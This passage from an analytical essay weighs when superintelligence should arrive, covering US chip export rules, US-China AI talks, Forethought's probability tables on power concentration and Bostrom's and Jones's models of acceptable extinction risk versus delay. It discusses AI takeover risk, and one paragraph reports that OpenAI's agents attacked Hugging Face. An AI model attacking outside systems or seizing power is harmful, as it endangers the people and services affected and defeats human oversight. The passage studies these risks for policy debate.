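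The US Commerce Department tried to close the gap on 16 November, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from those countries.

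Even if the rule worked perfectly, it might delay China by only a few months. If China lost a quarter of its computing capacity at once, and the rest kept growing as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, it would return to its old level in about three months. Recovery would probably take longer in practice, since some of China's growth in capacity has come from smuggled and rented chips. Controls that slowed this growth for many years would do much more to preserve the American lead, and would weaken the argument that democracies must hurry.

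### The case for waiting for laws and warnings

If AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects the world to look much as it did in early 2026. Outside the software industry, companies and governments would have made little use of AI. The American government would have spent little on safety research, and no binding international agreement would cover the most powerful systems. If this happened in 2035 instead, officials would have had years to get used to AI and to learn from any damage it had done.

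An early takeoff may also concentrate power more. Forethought expects an early takeoff to be faster than a later one, because it would come mostly from better software. One company or government could then gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. Taylor estimates that if the United States gained such an advantage, the chance of a coup there would be about 22 percent in 2027, 10 percent in 2035 and 7 percent in 2045.

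Few binding laws apply to frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce the largest risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress for rules that would limit the pace.

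More warning helps only if someone acts on it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tightened its controls, and several company heads called for a slower pace. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A few more years of incidents might change his mind or his successor's, or people might get used to the incidents.

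Public opinion could also change in either direction. A backlash over data centres and lost jobs may bring stricter laws, but by then many voters might depend on AI for medical advice or much of their news. Forethought expects AI tools to help some people reason better and AI propaganda to mislead others, so the public may not become wiser with time.

### What the United States and China have agreed

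The September summit also produced a plan for regular talks. The first meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected it to lead the two governments to share methods of testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

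Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

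On the same trip, Trump said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The dispute over chips also remained unresolved. The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI risks while competing, which is a reason to doubt that only a quick American victory can prevent disaster. But neither has offered to slow down, and nothing they have announced would let one check what the other is training.

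Their cooperation also seems to depend a good deal on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If he is right, AI developed after 2028 could arrive at a more dangerous time. But a later date would also give officials longer to turn a personal understanding into a treaty.

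### Three dates compared

MacAskill and Taylor try to quantify these arguments. They ask how good the long-term future would be if AI systems became able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that no AI takeover follows. They also assume that nearly all the value lies in the chance of a near-best future. Each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. The table lists Taylor's guess first and MacAskill's second, and each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it.

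| Chance of success | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think their values through and bargain well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
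| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these results, the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI arrives on the medium date than on the early one, and 55 to 90 percent more than on the late one. The second range seems to contain an arithmetic error, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the medium date's advantage over the late one from 93 percent to about 75 percent on her figures.

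Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows the disagreement over timing most clearly. She puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage at 85 percent in 2027, 55 percent in 2035 and 35 percent in 2045, and the chance that China does at 10, 30 and 50 percent. She thinks a Chinese advantage would have about an even chance of leaving fewer than 20 people in control. On her estimates, the chance of such an outcome through an American coup is about 19 percent in 2027, 5.5 percent in 2035 and 2.5 percent in 2045, while the chance through China is about 5, 15 and 25 percent. Hurrying therefore raises the risk from an American coup and lowers the risk from China, but the total changes little, from 24 percent in 2027 to 20.5 in 2035 and 27.5 in 2045.

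Most of the difference between the dates comes from the last two probabilities, about values and reflection, which are also the hardest to check. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If we count only the first two rows, the medium date is just 4 to 6 percent better than the early one and 8 to 10 percent better than the late one.

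They warn that the early date could easily have ranked first under a slightly different model, or if they had done the same exercise on another day. Before doing the calculations, they had expected the late date to rank first because an early takeoff seemed chaotic. They changed their minds mainly because they had underestimated how much more likely a Chinese advantage becomes with time. Someone who thinks China will stay behind, or that its government would share power more widely than Taylor assumes, could reasonably still rank the late date first.

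The comparison also has to include AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is probably less likely if AI arrives later, since more people will have worked on preventing it and takeoff will probably be slower. The strongest counterargument is that current models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to teach them human values than it would be to teach models trained by some later method. If takeover is less likely later, that strengthens the case for the medium date over the early one.

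Whether to wait from 2035 until 2045 is much less clear. Assuming futures after a takeover are worth nothing, Taylor's corrected figures imply that the wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 75 percent, for example from 50 to 88 percent. On the first two rows alone, a rise from 80 to about 87 percent would be enough. Whether a long delay looks worthwhile therefore depends on the guesses about values and reflection.

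The note compares worlds where AI comes early with worlds where it comes late, so better guesses still wouldn't tell us what happens when somebody deliberately changes the date. AI may come late because it is hard to build, and that difficulty would also slow takeoff. A government that delays AI by eight years doesn't make it any harder to build. The delay gives the government time for laws and research, but it may not slow takeoff, and an overhang could even speed it up.

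### Could enforcing a slowdown cause lock-in?

Waiting for better laws may require a powerful government. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. To stop secret training runs, a state might have to track chips, inspect data centres and watch researchers. It could later use the same powers against journalists or opposition parties, and the country could become more totalitarian.

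A pause might also shift AI development to the armed forces. If the law made an exception for national security, civilian companies would stop while military programmes continued. The work would then focus more on weapons, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill in alignment. A president who wanted to seize power could find the most capable systems already under military command.

A temporary ban might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Officials could likewise postpone the end of the ban each time the agreed date arrived. Even if no official ever changed their mind, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and so have less reason to hurry than the old and the sick.

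These dangers depend on the kind of pause. If the leading company pauses until its rivals catch up, no inspectors are needed, but the pause may last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of military exceptions and coups. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if an angry public movement brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An international ban could prevent military exceptions by covering military programmes too. But strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, while under weak enforcement it would continue in the countries least willing to cooperate.

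How intrusively a pause on dangerous AI training must be enforced depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. The run would need about 33,000 chips after one year, which only a large data centre has, but about 400 after five years and only two after ten. Inspectors could enforce a one-year pause by visiting a few hundred buildings, but a ten-year ban might require them to monitor ordinary offices and homes. Methods would probably improve more slowly than this during a ban, but a short pause is still far easier to enforce without a police state.

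Some of the rules needed for a short pause already exist or are planned. The American chip rule makes data centres find out who owns and controls their customers, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These rules apply to businesses with very large computers and don't require anyone to read private messages. Governments could still extend them, as they have often extended emergency powers.

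A ban on advanced AI also seems unlikely to last as long as an AI takeover. A government that really stopped developing AI would lack the undying AI enforcers that could make lock-in permanent. Its officials would age and disagree, voters or rebels could remove them, and a later government could lift the ban. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant power or a world body with broad control over timing. The greatest danger may be a government that bans AI for everyone else and secretly keeps building it.

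Developing AI quickly also carries political dangers. With no pause in place, armies are adopting AI, and companies are already building systems that could help a government watch its citizens. On Taylor's figures, the chance of extreme concentration of power through an American coup is more than three times as high in 2027 as in 2035. Someone who fears a surveillance state should compare the powers needed to enforce a pause with those a government would gain from having the most advanced AI early.

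Badly timed warnings can also do harm. If people pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Campaigners who predict a catastrophe that doesn't happen may lose credibility. The record so far is mildly reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023 went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace.

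Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a time when the United States and China are nearly level in AI. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. The pause would avoid most of the dangers of a long ban and give both sides a few months to fix urgent safety problems. Each government would also have to let the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, into some of its most closely guarded buildings, which goes far beyond the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described.

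## Weighing earlier benefits against a permanent loss

Suppose the United States and China could agree to delay advanced AI by a year, and all sides accepted that the delay would cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 20 percent to 19. People could still disagree about whether to delay. About 62 million people would die during that year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might have saved most of them. But the delay would give the 8.2 billion people now alive a slightly better chance of survival, and future generations a slightly better chance of being born.

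On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is good or bad only because of its effect on people who already exist. On an *impersonal view*, all the lives in the outcome matter, including those of people who will exist only if humanity survives. People who agree on every probability can therefore favor opposite policies if they hold different views.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) takes the impersonal view and first estimates how many lives delay would prevent, which seems to favor hurrying. Our supercluster has about ten trillion stars. If people could settle it, with ten billion living around each star, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

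Extinction, however, would prevent all of those lives, not just a few seconds' worth. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion years. On the same figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

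The number of stars makes no difference to this comparison, because delay and extinction both lose lives in the same galaxies. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts and whether later years count as much as earlier ones. If each year counted 1 percent less than the year before, a one-year delay would make the whole future about 1 percent less valuable, so the delay would have to cut a 20 percent risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. Most utilitarians reject such discounting, since it makes a person's suffering matter less merely because it happens later. If humanity's end comes at a certain stage of technology rather than on a fixed date, as in one of Ord's cases, delay loses even less than Bostrom assumed.

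He also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive today could live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if technology could greatly extend lives, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people would die of old age before that technology arrived. He first calculated how to balance these risks in 2026.

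### Forty years or 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average living person can expect about 40 more years. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent.

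Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will soon die without a dangerous operation. Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if they survive its development. Developing it then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would fall to 33 percent.

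A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In the next version of the model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly rate after it (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, p is about 19 percent. Someone who starts with a risk of 50 percent should wait 9.4 years, and someone who starts with 80 percent should wait 13.8 years, before launching a system that still has about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

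These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
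| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still fast enough to justify the delay. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

The last column treats each year of life as 3 percent less valuable for every year it lies in the future. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent limit therefore holds only if people care as much about being alive in the year 3000 as about being alive next year.

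Discounting can also favour hurrying. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want the better life to start soon. With a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good, the now-or-never limit rises again to about 72 percent.

Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them. He uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want a better than 60 percent chance of winning. Accounting for this risk aversion lengthens the best waits, but not by much. With a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good, a starting risk of 50 percent and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

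### What one more year has to achieve

Governments and companies are more likely to have to choose whether to delay a launch by a few months or a year than whether to launch now or never. If the risk is 20 percent, how far would a year's delay have to lower it for living people to benefit overall?

At Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40, 2.5 percent of people die during the year. Launching at once gives each person an 80 percent chance of a very long life. After a year's delay, a person has to survive both the year and the launch, so the chance of a very long life is 97.5 percent of the chance of a safe launch by then. To bring it back to 80 percent, the chance of a safe launch has to rise to about 82 percent. A year's delay therefore improves a person's chance of a very long life if it cuts the risk of the launch by more than about two percentage points.

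But 1 in 40 is much higher than the world's actual annual death rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the population. He gets the higher rate by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a constant 2.5 percent a year, but most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. At the actual rate, the delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

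The lower threshold is easy to check by counting deaths. Of the 62 million people who die during the year, an immediate launch would have saved 80 percent, or about 50 million. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so cutting the risk by 0.6 points offsets those 50 million deaths.

| Whose lives count | Cut in a 20% risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
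| Living people, at a death rate of 2.5% a year | About 2 points |
| Living people, at the actual death rate of 0.75% | About 0.6 points |
| Everyone who might ever live, with a billion-year future | Less than a ten-millionth of a point |

This arithmetic leaves out discounting and whatever people would enjoy during the extra year. It also works only for short delays, because the death rate among people alive today rises as they age. Over several decades, Bostrom's even rate is more realistic.

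Whether a delay is justified can depend on which death rate is used. In the earlier example, safety work halves a 20 percent risk every five years. If all of that work needs calendar time, waiting a year cuts the risk by 2.6 percentage points, which is enough to justify the wait at either death rate. If only half of it does, the cut is 1.3 points, which is enough at the actual death rate but not at Bostrom's. So a person who cares only about the living, and who accepts everything in Bostrom's model except the death rate, may favour a delay that would not be justified at his rate.

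### The old, the young and the sick

The interests of living people also conflict. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a one-year delay benefits them if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. For a frail 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying, the delay would have to cut that risk by about four points. The sick and the poor are in a similar position to the old because they tend to have fewer years left, and those with hard lives have less to lose.

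Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch for anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off. He rejects the opposing argument for waiting longer, that a person who has lived to 70 has already had a full life and society should protect the young first. He replies that old age seems unattractive mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

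People's concern for their relatives complicates this. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may prefer an early one so that she lives to benefit. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Research on ageing that doesn't need superintelligence could weaken the case for hurrying, because people who expect to live longer can more safely wait for a safer launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists and initially carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years at the ordinary death rate, but 6.3 years if medicine has already lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. It rises to about 15 years if people also discount the future at 1.5 percent a year instead of 3.

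### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike the heart patient, who decides whether to have surgery, most people have not been asked about superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that nobody should launch it without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that people want what is good for them according to the model. He thinks the average person would find the question absurd if offered a thousand-year life in return for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

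In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a similar objection that an adviser can set out what a patient stands to gain or lose without taking over the decision. He expects that the processes that decide AI's future won't be the most legitimate ones, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point that a company which acts on the result is gambling with the lives of other people, most of whom have never heard of the calculation.

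Häggström is also angry that the paper leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish. He fears that politicians will remember its conclusion but forget that it considers only existing people. Bostrom states this limit openly and says his results don't by themselves support any policy. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may form part of a more plausible overall view, like one party in a parliament. Someone who also gives the impersonal view some weight would still have to combine the two, and the paper doesn't explain how.

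One reader tested the model with a different bargain. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Each person, not knowing which group they will be in, can expect 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without the machine. The first model therefore rates this machine the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the first machine monstrous, but the second is worse if we care at all about humanity continuing, because the first leaves survivors who could have children.

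Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that he added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the average outcome is the same, and that the massacre leaves a great inequality between its victims and its survivors. Both differences are real, but neither does much to justify risking extinction, because a company that knowingly launches a system with a large chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

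Even a modest wish for humanity to survive can justify a much longer wait before launching AI. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5 percent each year. Bostrom's undiscounted model recommends launching after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32 percent and living people have an average life expectancy of about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years to improve humanity's chances, they could wait about 22 years and launch with a risk of 16 percent, about half the risk at nine years.

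Readers of the paper disagreed about whether people have such a wish. Some pointed to falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. Others replied that people care about their children's future and would hate the world to end. Falling birth rates are poor evidence of indifference, because people who want fewer children may still care whether anyone has children at all. Bostrom agreed that a wish for the world not to end matters, but said it belonged in a separate impersonal analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

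Another reader objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. The model wouldn't have justified a hopeless gamble, since it requires a real chance of success. But it would have justified each generation accepting odds like those in the 10 percent example. If ten generations had each taken a 19 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 12 percent chance of surviving to the present.

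Bostrom's limit also counts only extinction. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, in which case people could rationally accept an even higher chance of misalignment. Some of his readers worry instead that an AI, or a dictator who controlled one, might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The model cannot represent this because it gives the worst outcome a value of zero years.

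### When the prize is money

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI by what people can buy, and this often makes them more cautious. Chad Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* describes a hypothetical AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. A planner must decide how long to use it before switching it off for good.

Each further year of using the AI makes people 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. Jones assumes that it is worth about six times as much at the start. If doubling people's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a 33 percent risk of extinction. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, they should stop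 after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a figure between these two, for which the same calculation gives about eight years and a risk of 8 percent.

Two planners who agree on the growth rate and the danger can choose very different speeds because they disagree about how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, since a person can enjoy an extra healthy decade much as they enjoyed the last one. As Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work, the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI can also reduce mortality. Much of the disagreement between Jones's cautious planners and Bostrom's impatient ones therefore depends on whether, and how soon, superintelligence would end ageing.

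*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares scenarios that range from extinction to abundance. It finds that a rational person would devote substantial resources to avoiding extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. Their result and Bostrom's can both be right, because he values different benefits than they do.

Jones's 2025 paper on how much to spend against AI's existential risk considers a third option, paying for safety. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If people could spread the payment over ten or twenty years, spending 5 to 10 percent of annual income would be reasonable, provided the money removed the risk completely. Allowing for the chance that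 it wouldn't, Jones still finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

Selfish people have good reason to pay for research that makes an early launch less dangerous, which weakens the idea that they should want speed and only altruists should want safety. But safer methods can also lead people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Under Binder's model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors should accept a higher risk. Suppose a developer would refuse to launch at a 30 percent risk but would launch at 10 percent. A technique that achieves this reduction then exposes everyone else to a 10 percent risk they would not have faced. For this reason, Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always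 reduce existential risk.

### Learning before it is too late to turn back

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for slow adoption without counting the welfare of distant generations. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, they study a technology that makes firms more productive but might cause a disaster, and firms that adopt it may not be able to switch back. Society learns over time how dangerous the technology is. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as confidence in its safety grows.

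The same chance of harm can justify delaying a technology if the harm would be permanent, but not if people could undo it. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 this year but has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and everyone will know by next year whether it is. If the harm is permanent and amounts to a loss of 100, adopting now gains 10 but loses 20 on average, so it is better to wait. If people could undo the harm after a year, with a total loss of 20, the average loss would be only 4, and they should adopt now.

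Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly, when the damage a mistake could do is large and grows with the technology's productivity. AI that runs power grids and armies could fit these conditions better than AI that writes advertisements, so the argument supports adopting AI at different speeds for different uses.

The case for gradual adoption applies to AI takeover only if people can learn about the danger beforehand, either from weaker systems or from the confined testing that would produce Bostrom's "safety windfall".

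### Is the far future too uncertain to count?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh effects on the distant future. Holding a door for a stranger may change when she gets home, when she conceives a child and therefore which child she has. That child's descendants could include a great doctor or a tyrant. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) argues that such cases need not trouble us much. We have no reason to think that holding the door is more likely to produce the tyrant than letting it close, so the unknown effects cancel out in our estimates.

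She is more worried about cases where we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria changes population, economic growth and politics, and each of these changes might help or harm later generations. It would be arbitrary to assume these effects cancel out. Changing the pace of AI looks like this second kind of case. A delay could give safety researchers more time, but it could also let an overhang build up or help a dictatorship catch up.

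Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines a related worry. Later events may cancel any improvement we make to the world, and the chance that they have done so grows with time. Tarsney models this and finds that the case for focusing on the far future can survive if we simply maximise expected value. But the case may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, such as a civilisation spreading across the galaxies, and some people reasonably refuse to base their decisions on those alone.

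The worry is much weaker for extinction in the next few decades because, as Ord argued, it would come soon and rule out any later recovery. Extinction would also matter enormously even if we ignored everything after this century, because it would kill every living person. Jones's case for spending on safety, for instance, is based only on the interests of people alive today.

The impersonal argument for delay also works if the future is much shorter than a billion years. Suppose that humanity, if it survives AI, faces a 0.1 percent chance of some other extinction every year. Its future would then last 1,000 years on average, so cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point would be worth ten years. If that risk is 20 percent, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.08 points, still far less than the 0.6 points needed to justify it for living people. If the later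 danger were 1 percent a year, the future would last only a century on average, and the impersonal threshold would rise to about 0.8 points, above the threshold for living people.

Cluelessness is a more serious problem for judging what a delay would do. Suppose someone thinks a year's delay has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by two points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by two points, perhaps by letting an overhang build up. On average, the delay cuts the risk by 0.4 points. At the actual death rate, that reduction is too small to justify the delay for people now living, but it is millions of times larger than it would have to be under Bostrom's impersonal argument. If the chances were 49 and 51 percent instead, the same delay would be clearly wrong on the impersonal view. No one can estimate the effects of a delay that precisely, so people who count all future lives equally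 may agree on how much is at stake and still have little idea which speed to choose.
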